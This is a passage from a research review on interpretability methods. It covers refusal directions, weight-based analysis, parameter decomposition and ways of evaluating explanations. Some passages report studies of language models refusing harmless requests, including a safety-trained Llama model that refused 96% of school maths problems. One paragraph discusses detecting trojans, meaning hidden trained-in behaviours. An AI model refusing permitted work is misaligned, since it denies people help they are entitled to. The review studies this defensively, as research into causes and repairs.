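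A language model again did the classification. The researchers checked only 25 of its answers and agreed with 88% of them. Some concept-based methods also explain predictions, so 31% overestimates the share of work on representations. Even without concept-based methods, mechanistic interpretability had become as common as attribution. Data attribution, the study of which training examples were responsible for an output, was the least common topic at 2%. It addresses a question about predictions, but received far less attention at these conferences than the study of internal features.

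Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Feature attribution was by far the most popular choice, used by 70.6%. More than half cited ease of implementation or good documentation as a reason for their choice, and 29.4% cited rigorous research. The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond. But the results fit Calderon and Reichart's finding that convenient software drives adoption outside language research.

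Counts based on the field's name make it look smaller. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" in Scopus, a large database of publications, returned only 23 items for 2024, up from three in 2022, and describes interest as limited compared with other explainability research. But 19% of 617 papers is about 117, from just three conferences in two years, so many papers on the subject evidently don't use the phrase where a database search would find it. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on the topic across three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as before. The totals are hard to reconcile, but all the sources that track the topic over time show rapid growth.

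Representations are not generally neglected in 2026. Gilpin and colleagues reported in 2018 that representations were studied less than predictions, but on little evidence. Questions about predictions were still a clear majority in language research up to 2024, though probably by a smaller margin than the count suggests. At the main machine-learning conferences, work on internals had caught up with work on predictions by 2023–24 and may have moved ahead, partly because of sparse autoencoders. Such work remains rare in most fields that only apply language models. Gilpin and colleagues attributed the gap to the difficulty of evaluating explanations of representations. The growth in work on internals counts against this, because it came while those explanations were still hard to evaluate.

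### Methods that connect the two

Gilpin and colleagues also called for research that spans their classes. To explain a refusal, for example, a method of this kind would trace how particular words lead, through an internal representation, to the output.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, do this by using an internal direction to score words. They first took 96 prompts and added either a word associated with harm, such as "bomb", or a neutral word of the same length, such as "garden". For each pair they subtracted the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. The average of these differences is a direction, μ. To score a new word w, they add it to a set of harmless prompts p that the model tends to refuse, and measure how far the activations h move along μ:

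score(w) = average over p of [h(p + w) − h(p)] · μ / |μ|

They scored 71,583 words in this way for one model, Qwen3.5-4B. They then added each of the ten highest-scoring words to harmless prompts that the model almost always answered. For this test, they used scores computed on a similar set of prompts. The high-scoring words raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than neutral words did. They also used a direction of this kind to find the word most responsible for the refusal of a harmless prompt, and replaced it with a synonym. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2.

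The position of the activations mattered. At the added word itself, the difference between "bomb" and "garden" mostly reflected which word it was and barely predicted refusal (correlation about 0.2). At the end of the prompt, the correlation was 0.65, even for prompts and words not used to find the direction. Looking only at how the model encodes the word "bomb" would have missed the part that affects the output.

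*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces refusals of harmless requests back to the training data. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but those requests also contain innocent phrases such as "Can you help me" and "create a video". The researchers removed the harmful content from the training requests and kept the rest. After safety training, a model was more likely to refuse a harmless request if the request produced activations close to those produced by one of the remaining pieces of text.

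That is only a correlation, but a repair based on it worked. The researchers used the leftovers to write 248 harmless training examples with helpful answers, and included them in the safety training of a Llama model. The model then refused 1% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 96% when they used about 22,000 general-purpose examples instead. However, the repaired model also complied with harmful requests more often, 8% of the time instead of 1% on one test.

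Nobody has directly counted methods that follow the whole path from words to output. Calderon and Reichart assign each paper a single type of mechanism, so a paper using such a method would appear under only one part of the path. The available proxies are all low. Concept-to-output explanations account for 2% of the papers Calderon and Reichart classify. Methods based on causal inference account for 5.2% in language research and 1.9% elsewhere. In the grammar review, the closest proxy is the share of interventions, which is 19%.

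These figures suggest that methods connecting the two questions are scarcer than methods for either question alone, and that this gap is more consistent across communities than the one between representations and predictions. However, patching and TCAV already link internal states to outputs, and the refusal studies go further by starting from individual words. Refusal is unusually convenient to study, because it is easy to tell whether a model has refused and a single direction has a large effect on whether it does. Many other behaviours, such as giving subtly misleading advice, are harder to score, and researchers may not find one direction that controls them.

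## Which methods can work without data, and why are there few?

All the refusal studies above started from prompts that researchers had written or collected. Most interpretability methods need inputs, and a poor choice of inputs can spoil the result. A few methods use only the model's weights.

### From weights alone to the training set

Data requirements form a rough ladder, with the least demanding methods at the top of this table:

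| Data needed | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the weights | Projecting a neuron's weights onto the vocabulary | A large weight may never affect a real output |
| One input | Saliency map from gradients | The scores hold only for small changes |
| An unlabelled sample | Finding the texts that most excite a neuron | The sample may lack the inputs that matter |
| Labelled or contrasting examples | Probe | The probe may learn a quirk of the examples |
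| The training set | Influence functions | Large models require crude approximations |

A gradient computed at a single input describes the model's behavior only very close to that input. Räuker and colleagues point out that explanations based on such gradients are only as valid as the linear approximation behind them. Suppose a model outputs y = max(0, x − 1). At x = 0.5 the gradient is zero, so x seems not to matter, but raising x to 3 would change the output from 0 to 2.

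A sample of texts can mislead researchers when it leaves out something a neuron responds to. If a neuron responds to both French and chess notation, a researcher whose sample has no chess notation will think it responds only to French.

A different risk with labels is that they may correlate with something else in the data. If the plural sentences in a probe's training data happen to be longer than the singular ones, the probe can score well by detecting length instead of grammatical number. Held-out sentences from the same collection won't expose the mistake because they share the correlation. Labels also cost money. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, note that explaining a model through concepts requires a new or newly annotated dataset, which is especially impractical when the user has no particular concept in mind.

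Influence functions need the data that the model learned from. For a training example z and a new input x, the estimate is:

influence(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, a measure of the model's error, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The result estimates how the error on x would change if training gave z slightly more emphasis. For a model with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, and the researcher has to repeat the calculation for every training example. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that runs 80 times faster, partly because it considers only training examples whose activations resemble those for x. This version would miss an influential example that doesn't resemble x.

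Methods lower in the table need more specific data, but not always more of it. A probe may need only a few hundred labelled sentences, while one of the unlabelled-data methods described below used two billion tokens.

### How three taxonomies treat data

Most taxonomies separate local from global methods, but they disagree about where methods belong. TCAV, the method from the zebra example, is global in one of the surveys above and semi-local in another. The replacement taxonomy that Søgaard proposes settles such cases by looking at what a method does with data. It treats a method as a function of a model and a sample of inputs, built from three kinds of step:

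- a forward step runs the inputs, perhaps after altering them, through the model;
- a backward step passes gradients or relevance scores back through the model;
- an inductive step fits new parameters by minimising some objective over the model and the sample.

A method is global if it includes an inductive step, and local otherwise. On the other dimension, a method is backward if it includes a backward step, and forward otherwise.

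A method is global if it relies on a representative sample and local if it does not. A gradient saliency map is local because it uses one photograph and fits nothing, and backward because it passes gradients back through the model. TCAV is global because it learns the direction for "stripes" from a set of examples, even if that direction is then applied to a single picture. Methods that explain a small group of inputs count as local if they fit nothing. This removes the semi-local category, whose column contained half the blanks in Zhang and colleagues' table.

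Søgaard uses these definitions to derive results for whole classes of methods. For example, it follows from standard learning theory that a global method can at best be ε-faithful, where ε is the expected error of the part it fitted, and only for inputs from the same distribution as the sample. If a probe has an expected error of 5% on news articles, the theory does not limit its error on poetry.

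Søgaard also concludes that local methods can't be unfaithful, since they read quantities directly from the model instead of fitting an approximation of it. This conclusion depends on a narrow meaning of "unfaithful". A saliency map can show the gradients exactly and still mislead someone who takes them for the reasons behind the model's output, but Søgaard counts that as misinterpretation rather than unfaithfulness.

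Two kinds of method are harder to classify under this scheme. LIME fits a linear model around one input, which looks like an inductive step, yet Søgaard lists it as local, presumably because the fit needs only one real input and altered copies of it. A method that uses only weights has no sample to fit anything to, so under a strict reading of the definition it is local, even when it describes what a neuron does for every input.

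Sun and colleagues sort methods for language models by the data split they examine. Training-based methods, such as influence functions, find the training examples responsible for a prediction. Test-based methods, such as saliency maps, find the parts of the new input responsible for it. Hybrid methods look for the training examples that caused the model to focus on a particular part of the input. The survey's overview cites 42 representative works on test-based methods, eight on training-based methods and one on hybrids. The survey has no category for methods that use neither split, so it couldn't reveal a shortage of them.

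Madsen and colleagues' table comes closer to showing which methods need data. Its rows are ways of communicating an explanation, and its columns are kinds of information used to produce one. The columns run from black-box methods, which only run the model, to white-box methods, which have access to every weight and operation. Separate symbols mark methods that need an additional dataset. A method that needs little access to the model may still need data. Behavioural tests of grammar, for example, are black-box, but somebody has to write suitable sentences, such as pairs that share most of their words and differ in meaning. By contrast, rotating a model's word embeddings so that each dimension stands for a recognisable group of words requires access to those weights but no sentences.

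That rotation is in the row for vocabulary explanations, which describe how a model relates words to each other. The row has only two entries, both based on word embeddings. Madsen and colleagues call recent work of this kind quite limited and regret that it rarely looks beyond the embeddings.

### Reading weights through the vocabulary

Other researchers have extended the idea to the rest of the network. To choose its next token, a language model multiplies its final internal state by a matrix U, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can do the same with a neuron's output weights w:

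z = wU

The neuron promotes the tokens with the highest scores in z. If these are "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Friday", the neuron probably relates to days of the week. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) applied such projections to parameters throughout the model, without running it. After GPT-2 was fine-tuned on film reviews, projecting the changes in its weights produced words that express opinions about films.

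*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) uses the approach to work out what attention heads do. For each head, they compute a table M = EWU with one score for each pair of tokens, where E is the matrix of input embeddings, W is the head's own transformation and U is the unembedding matrix. The entry for "France" and "Paris" measures how strongly the head promotes "Paris" when it attends to "France". To test whether a head maps countries to capitals, they counted how often the correct capital was among the top scores in its country's row. They ran tests like this for 20 relations in six models.

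They then ran the models to check the results. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores from the weights were compared with what the heads promoted on real prompts, and the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations. It was lower for a few, such as mapping a word to its last letter, where it was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could use the rest of the prompt. Removing heads gave stronger evidence. In one test, a model's accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to zero when they removed the heads that the method had picked out, but only to 95% when they removed randomly chosen heads.

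This version of the method needs a list of countries and capitals, which amounts to labelled data even though the model never processes it. A second version finds each head's most prominent pairs without a list and asks GPT-4o to describe them. It found operations for 62% of the heads in two models.

Neurons are harder because one neuron often mixes several concepts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, separate them with a statistic called kurtosis, which is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest have scores near the average. Neurons already known to encode a single concept tend to have high kurtosis. Their method, ROTATE, therefore looks for a direction v that stays close to the neuron's weights w but has higher kurtosis. It minimises:

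−λ log(1 + kurtosis(vU)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The cosine term penalises directions that differ from w, and λ sets its weight relative to the rest of the objective. After finding a direction, the procedure masks the tokens with extreme scores and starts again, so that the next direction captures something else.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested ROTATE on 100 neurons from each of two layers in two models. For every direction, a language model wrote a description, then some texts that matched it and some that didn't. A direction passed if the matching texts activated the neuron more than the others did. Depending on the layer, 46% to 71% of directions passed, compared with 34% to 49% for the better of two methods based on sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% for a random baseline.

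The result is impressive for a search that never runs the model, but only the search worked without data. The descriptions drew on texts that activated the neuron as well as on the top tokens. The researchers also chose layers whose weights align well with the vocabulary. Two simpler weight-based methods did no better than chance, so projection alone isn't enough.

### Taking weight matrices apart

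Parameter decomposition tries to split a model's weights into parts that each do one job. In its recent forms, it writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of the direction v is in its input and adds a matching amount of u to its output. The aim is to find pieces such that only a few are necessary for any one input.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) tried the approach on three toy models and largely recovered their separate computations, but Apollo Research reports that this took a lot of tuning and that some computations remained mixed together. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method less sensitive to tuning and applied it to slightly larger networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) then extended this method to small transformers.

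*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed all 24 weight matrices between the input and output embeddings of a small language model, which had four layers and 67 million parameters. For each input, removing the pieces judged unimportant, fully or partly and in any combination, must preserve the output. This requirement catches pieces that cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, a test that only removed both together would wrongly call them unnecessary, though removing either one alone changes the output. The researchers can't check every combination, so during training an adversarial search looks for the most damaging ones.

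The decomposition had about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each position in a text. Many had a recognisable role, and the researchers changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing a single piece. But with only the pieces marked as necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A longer adversarial search also found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal wrecked the output.

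Although this work is about weights, it depends heavily on data, because the method learns from text which pieces matter. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that weights alone don't determine the right decomposition. A tiny matrix illustrates the problem:

[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

[1 0; 0 1] = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½]

Both sums are correct and use two simple pieces, and the matrix alone gives no reason to prefer either. If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first sum is better because each input needs only one piece. If they are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second is better for the same reason.

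Cao and colleagues therefore learn the pieces together with features of the model's activations, so that each piece switches on with one feature. They also train the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix being studied, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues use the model's final output. This let them analyse single matrices in models as large as Qwen-3-8B, using two billion tokens for each matrix.

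To compare the methods, Cao and colleagues gave a language model judge five texts, four that activate one piece and one that activates another, and asked it to find the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the judge succeeded 62% of the time with the new method and 20% with the adversarial one, which is no better than guessing. Adding their local training signal to the adversarial method improved it, but it remained weaker than the new one. The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* had called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The comparison suggests that it needed further changes first, although Cao and colleagues ran both methods themselves and tested one matrix per model.

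ROTATE needs no data sample because it uses the vocabulary to favor some directions over others, in place of the typical inputs used in the matrix example. Data-free methods are probably scarce largely because this substitute has limited use. The vocabulary is a good guide only in some layers of language models, and image classifiers have nothing quite like it.

### Making inputs to order

Feature synthesis works without data in another way, by creating images that excite a chosen neuron. As Räuker and colleagues note, this means it isn't limited to any particular dataset. Researchers can also generate several images for one neuron and add a term that rewards differences between them, which makes it less likely that they see only one of the things the neuron responds to.

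Methods that work without data might help find trojans, which are hidden behaviours that somebody has trained into a model. Suppose an image classifier labels any picture with a small green star as a fish. Ordinary photographs don't contain the star, so searching through them would never reveal the rule. An image synthesised to maximise the "fish" output might include the star. But it could just as well show fins and scales, which also increase that output, so a normal-looking image doesn't rule out a trojan.

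### Do weights mean anything without inputs?

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) give good evidence in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that weights can mislead anyone who ignores inputs. They trained a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters and computed the roughly 331 million direct links between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. In one example, the model has read "ACETYLCHOLINE" up to "IN" and has to predict the final "E". The largest direct link from "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this link has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. Such links arise because the model has to pass many connections through a narrow channel, where they interfere with each other.

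Large links can also cancel out. One feature detects line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive direct inputs come from positions in the text. A second path carries almost exactly the opposite signal, so position has little effect on whether the feature is active.

Turner and colleagues measured each link's effect on the output over 537 million tokens to find the links that matter. Removing the 70% with the smallest effects barely changed the model's performance, while removing links by size did far more damage. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest links were among the most helpful, but it took data to tell this case from the one with "utions".

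Elhelo and Geva argue against relying on data because an attention head can behave differently on different inputs, so a sample may miss some of what the head does. Finding everything it does could require running the model on its whole training corpus, which would take a lot of compute and may be impossible if the corpus isn't public. Their method found heads that earlier studies of the same operations had overlooked.

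Both arguments hold, because weights contain links that have no real effect and samples leave out behaviour that matters. If a link stays unused throughout a large sample, it may be interference or it may belong to a behaviour with a rare trigger, and researchers cannot tell which from its size or from the sample. Turner and colleagues' measure would discard the link either way, because it counts only effects on the training data. Methods based on weights are therefore most useful for suggesting what a head or neuron might do. Researchers can then write inputs to test this, much as Elhelo and Geva did with capitals.

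That example also suggests how to fill some of the blank cells for methods that answer questions about predictions without data. Elhelo and Geva found heads that help explain why a model gives correct capitals, which is a question about a kind of output, and they did so without running the model. One version of their method also needs no list of pairs, which shows that those cells could be filled at least in part. Explaining one particular output still requires the input, because what the model did depends on it.

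## How are methods tested, and which tests are missing?

Elhelo and Geva tested their descriptions of attention heads by removing the heads, but they could also have tested whether the descriptions helped an engineer repair a faulty model. Researchers choose how to test a method in each study, so a blank in a gap map's column for a kind of test means either that nobody has run that experiment or that the mapmaker did not find it.

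A table in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* records which attribution methods have passed a randomisation check. Researchers randomise a model's weights and see whether the explanation changes. If a saliency map looks the same afterwards, it can't be describing what the model learned. Plain gradient maps passed, and a variant called guided backpropagation failed. The entries for LIME and two main versions of SHAP are blank. The survey lists these results separately from the methods' mathematical properties because the results depend on the implementation, the network and the dataset.

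### Three levels of test

The three kinds of test in the illustrative grid come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which ranks them by how close they are to real use:

- Functionally grounded tests are the computed proxies. Researchers might measure how few features a model uses.
- Human-grounded tests are the studies with people. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change in the input to get a different output.
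- Application-grounded tests are the real tasks. Doctors make diagnoses with the help of an explanation, or students use a system's homework hints and then sit an exam.

The levels depend on each other. A researcher who presents a sparser model as more interpretable assumes that sparser models have already proved easier to understand in experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend computed proxies mainly for types of model that have passed such experiments. They also accept proxies when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

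The ranking combines two separate questions, whether people take part and whether the task is real. As a result, real tasks without human participants don't fit neatly into any of its three levels. For example, researchers might use an explanation to find and edit the weights that make a model answer a question about a capital city incorrectly, then measure whether its answers improve. Research on model editing often works this way.

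### A matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed a matrix with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and each method's measured performance on each task as the entries. For example, one entry might be how well a shallow decision tree helps doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30. The gap maps in earlier sections show whether work exists, while this matrix would also show how well the methods performed.

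A partly filled matrix could predict its own missing entries, much as a shop predicts what a customer will like from other customers' purchases. The usual technique gives each task t a short list of numbers aₜ and each method m a list bₘ, chosen so that:

performance(t, m) ≈ aₜ · bₘ

In the simplest case, each list has one number. Suppose method A scores 60 on the first task and 30 on the second, and method B scores 80 on the first. B's predicted score on the second task is 40, because A scored half as high on that task as on the first. With longer lists, researchers could try to work out what each number represents. Doshi-Velez and Kim guess that tasks will differ in how much time the user has, how expert the user is, whether the user wants to understand one decision or a general pattern, and which part of the problem nobody has fully specified.

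Filling such a matrix is expensive because every entry needs an experiment in a real setting. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested shared repositories of real problems, linked to experts who had agreed to take part. Counts of published tests roughly indicate how much of the matrix anyone could fill.

### What the counts show

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for papers with words such as "explain" or "interpret" in the title. They kept 361 papers, 312 of which introduced a method. For each of the 312, they recorded whether the evidence was only anecdotal, meaning a few examples that look convincing, or also included a quantitative test or a user study. For user studies, they also recorded whether the participants were domain experts in a real application or lay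 people doing a simplified task. They did not count tests of the model's own accuracy.

Of the papers, 33% had only anecdotal evidence, 58% had a quantitative test and 22% had a user study. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, or about 16 papers (5% of the total). Reliance on anecdotes fell over the period, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

With 312 methods and only ten tasks, the matrix would have 3,120 cells, so one entry from each of those 16 papers would fill about 0.5% of it. Later work and papers from medical journals would add more entries, but probably not enough to predict the remaining cells.

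Anecdotes are weak evidence because an explanation can look right and still be unfaithful. Nauta and colleagues cite work showing that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using the model. A reader may also wrongly blame the method when a faithful explanation looks absurd because the model relies on something absurd.

Quantitative tests can have the same weakness. Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness (another name for faithfulness) and coherence, which is agreement with what people already believe. Of the papers with quantitative tests, 73 examined just one property, and it was often coherence. The references they list for each automated test, drawn from all 361 papers, amount to a small gap map:

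| Test | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with domain knowledge | Compare the explanation with the one that people expect | 62 |
| Incremental deletion | Remove features in order of importance and record how the output changes | 31 |
| Controlled synthetic data | Train a model on data that forces it to reason in a known way, and see whether the explanation matches | 18 |
| Randomised weights | Scramble the model and check that the explanation changes | 5 |
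| Implementation invariance | Check that two models with identical outputs get the same explanation | 2 |
| Effect of feedback | Measure whether explanations improve after a user corrects them | 2 |

The shortage of randomisation tests looks like a real gap, since the test is easy to run and a method that fails it is useless for understanding what a model has learned. The shortage of invariance tests is less worrying, because two networks can give identical outputs but compute them differently, and a method that uses their internals may correctly produce different explanations for them.

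Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found a far lower share in a more recent count, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database, then searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", which left 253 papers. Three people checked whether each paper reported testing its explanations with people. They set aside 16 papers as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 reported such a test, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

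The headline figure is a lower limit. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers, and their search required "human" or "user" just before one of a few words, such as "test", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". They argue that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. Nauta and colleagues' 22% is a better estimate for new methods at leading conferences, because they checked every paper by hand. The two samples differ too much to show whether practice has got worse since 2020.

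Suh and colleagues' findings about the 128 papers that did involve people may be more useful. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many recruited students to stand in for pilots or doctors. Some researchers only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. Filling a gap in a taxonomy with a study like that would add little.

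Some methods don't need a user study. Nauta and colleagues report the objection that participants favour simple explanations close to what they expected, and that this penalises methods that show what a network really does. If a circuit analysis is only meant to identify which parts of a model do arithmetic, removing those parts is a better test than asking people whether they like the explanation. The lack of user studies matters most where researchers claim that an explanation will help someone do something.

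### Matching methods to uses

A user study needs a specific use to test, and researchers often leave this vague. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose a taxonomy with two sides. On one side are eight technical objectives, which are local and global versions of four aims:

- scoring how much each feature matters;
- finding a small change to the input that would change the output;
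- approximating the model with a simpler one;
- identifying the training examples that mattered most.

The other side lists the reasons people give for wanting explanations, such as debugging a model, deciding whether to trust it, or making a scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues drew a cloud between the two sides to show the general lack of established links.

They compare methods to medical instruments. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone and a heart monitor an irregular rhythm, but neither lets a doctor "understand" a patient's health in general. To link a method to a use, researchers and users first agree on a narrow problem, then choose methods that might solve it and test whether they do.

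In an example from Chen and colleagues, a data scientist wants to debug a model that detects objects in photographs. "Debugging" is too broad to test. Discussion reveals that the data scientist suspects that the model reports a tennis racket whenever a photograph contains a person. The specific problem is to detect reliance on an object that often appears alongside the target. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from reliance on objects that rarely appear together, which is harder to detect because there are few pictures to check. A method could detect one kind of reliance but not the other.

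Before choosing a method, a team should check whether it needs interpretability at all. Chen and colleagues cite a study of AI-assisted decisions in which showing people the model's confidence was competitive with giving them dedicated explanations. They also warn against applying a method built for one objective to another without checking that it still works.

A missing link differs from a blank in a table of methods because the method and the problem both already exist, but there is no evidence that the method helps with the problem. Dividing "debugging" into narrower problems creates more possible links, so most will stay untested however hard people work. A team with a real problem can start by testing methods on that problem.

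### Does an explanation change what anyone does?

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging research by whether it leads people to act differently in pursuit of some goal outside interpretability. They rate work on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify an action, from "could inform safety research" at the low end to full implementation details at the high end. Validation is how well they have shown that the action works. The paper gives examples of three combinations:

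- Low on both: early research on circuits, which recommended no particular action but gave later researchers something to build on.
- Concrete but unvalidated: proposals for checking what scientific models have learned, so that people can trust their predictions.
- Concrete and validated: methods for editing facts in a language model, and a study that extracted new chess concepts from the game-playing system AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

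The fourth combination, a vague proposal with strong validation, has no examples, since nobody can test an action without specifying it.

Orgad and colleagues describe their successful examples as "a relatively small fraction of the broader literature", but they don't count how many papers fall into each region. Their one relevant figure comes from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. This is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because people who submit to such a workshop are likely to care about applications, and a paper could avoid being flagged without having validated anything.

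They blame the shortage partly on incentives. A paper can get into a conference on the novelty of its method alone, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. They also object that researchers tend to compare interpretability methods only with each other, which can miss better alternatives. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, prompting and fine-tuning often did better than methods based on the model's internals.

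The paper mainly argues that the field lacks evaluation criteria more than it lacks methods. If that is right, blanks in the columns for tests deserve more attention than blanks in the rows for methods. The computer scientist David Bau objects to making practical use the main goal, because nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work is valuable and want it to continue. The circuit research in their first category supports Bau's point, because it would have scored badly on both dimensions when it was new.

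### When a claim goes further than its test

A study can include a good test and still draw a conclusion that the test doesn't support. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims and evidence by a three-step ladder from the study of causation. For refusal, the steps are:

- Association: do the model's activations predict whether it will refuse?
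- Intervention: does changing the activations change how often it refuses?
- Counterfactual: on one particular prompt where the model wrongly complied, what change would have made it refuse?

Evidence from one step does not establish a claim on a higher one. Suppose an early layer of a model computes a signal c, which equals 1 for 30% of prompts. The model copies c into a later activation h, but also sends it to the output by a separate route, and it refuses whenever c = 1. A probe on h would then predict every refusal. If an experimenter sets h to 1 on all prompts, however, the refusal rate stays at 30%, because the output never depended on h:

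p(refuse | h = 1) = 1

p(refuse | do(h = 1)) = 0.3

As before, "do" marks an imposed value. Joshi and colleagues cite a real example in which a probe accurately detected a property, but steering along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

Interventions have limits too. If changing a set of components changes the refusal rate, those components can influence refusal, but other parts of the model may too, so the experiment doesn't justify calling the set "the" refusal mechanism. A steering direction may also mix several concepts, so successful steering doesn't prove that the model has a single internal variable for the concept the direction is named after.

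Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals to see how common the mismatch is. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, placed each claim's wording and the method behind it on the ladder. The wording was at least one step above the method in 53.5% of claims, or 47% if they excused phrases that may be just convention. Papers on finding circuits had the highest average rate, at 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, at 35%.

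These percentages are uncertain. When seven language models repeated the exercise with the same instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The instructions also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". They treated "encodes" as a claim on the highest step, although a checklist in the same paper puts "X encodes Y" on the lowest. Some of the gaps would disappear under the checklist's reading. Joshi and colleagues say that the result concerns loose vocabulary and is not evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

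Joshi and colleagues' breakdown by method puts 36 claims on the first step, 150 on the second, and none on the third, which requires counterfactual evidence. Interventions are evidently routine in this sample, probably because they picked papers on mechanistic methods. In the grammar review, 19% of studies used interventions. The missing tests are those on the third step, such as showing that a component is necessary or that no other circuit would suffice.

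Differences in compute explain part of the pattern. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for finding the relevant parts of a language model, causal methods such as circuit discovery give the strongest evidence but also need the most compute, since they often require repeated interventions. Reading weights through the vocabulary needs little compute and gives mainly correlational evidence. The survey recommends using methods that need less compute to generate hypotheses and causal methods to confirm them.

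The same imbalance affects written descriptions of neurons and features. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) sorts studies of these descriptions by how researchers tested them. The most common test, with 12 studies in the paper's table, is simulation, in which a second language model reads the description and some text, then predicts where the neuron will be active. In the work that introduced this test, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

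A good simulation score shows that a description fits the inputs that activate a neuron, but not what the neuron does to the output. To test that, researchers can activate the neuron artificially and see whether the output changes as the description implies. Only three studies in the table ran a test like this. Seven used human judgement, which Feldhus and Kopf say is less common in this field than in related areas of language research. Joshi and colleagues say that automated scores for descriptions can be high even for features with random structure, so a high score may not mean that the method has found anything the model learned.

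### Benchmarks for mechanistic methods

New methods often come with their own tests, which makes the methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a shared benchmark with four tasks for language models: working out who receives an object in a sentence, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Researchers can submit a method's results for scoring on a private test set.

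One half of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. For a circuit C in a network N, faithfulness is:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how much higher the model scores the right answer than the answer to an altered version of the question, and ∅ is the model with every component patched. If m is 4 for the full model, −2 with everything patched and 2.5 with only the circuit left intact, then f = 4.5/6 = 0.75, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the behaviour.

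A larger circuit usually recovers more of the full model's performance, so Mueller and colleagues compute f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. The area under the curve of f against size measures how well the circuits perform the task, and the area between that curve and f = 1 measures how far they depart from the full model. If a circuit leaves out components that were causing errors, f may rise above 1, which improves the first score and worsens the second. Researchers had often used "faithfulness" to mean both performing the task well and matching the full model.

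The other half tests whether a method can locate a particular variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a list. An experimenter changes the variable inside the model and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method that learns from examples which part of the activations to swap, did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

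This is a serious result for a tool meant to improve on single neurons, but it covers only one use. The experimenter in this test already knows which variable to look for, which suits supervised methods. Sparse autoencoders are attractive partly because they might reveal features nobody had thought of, and the benchmark doesn't measure that.

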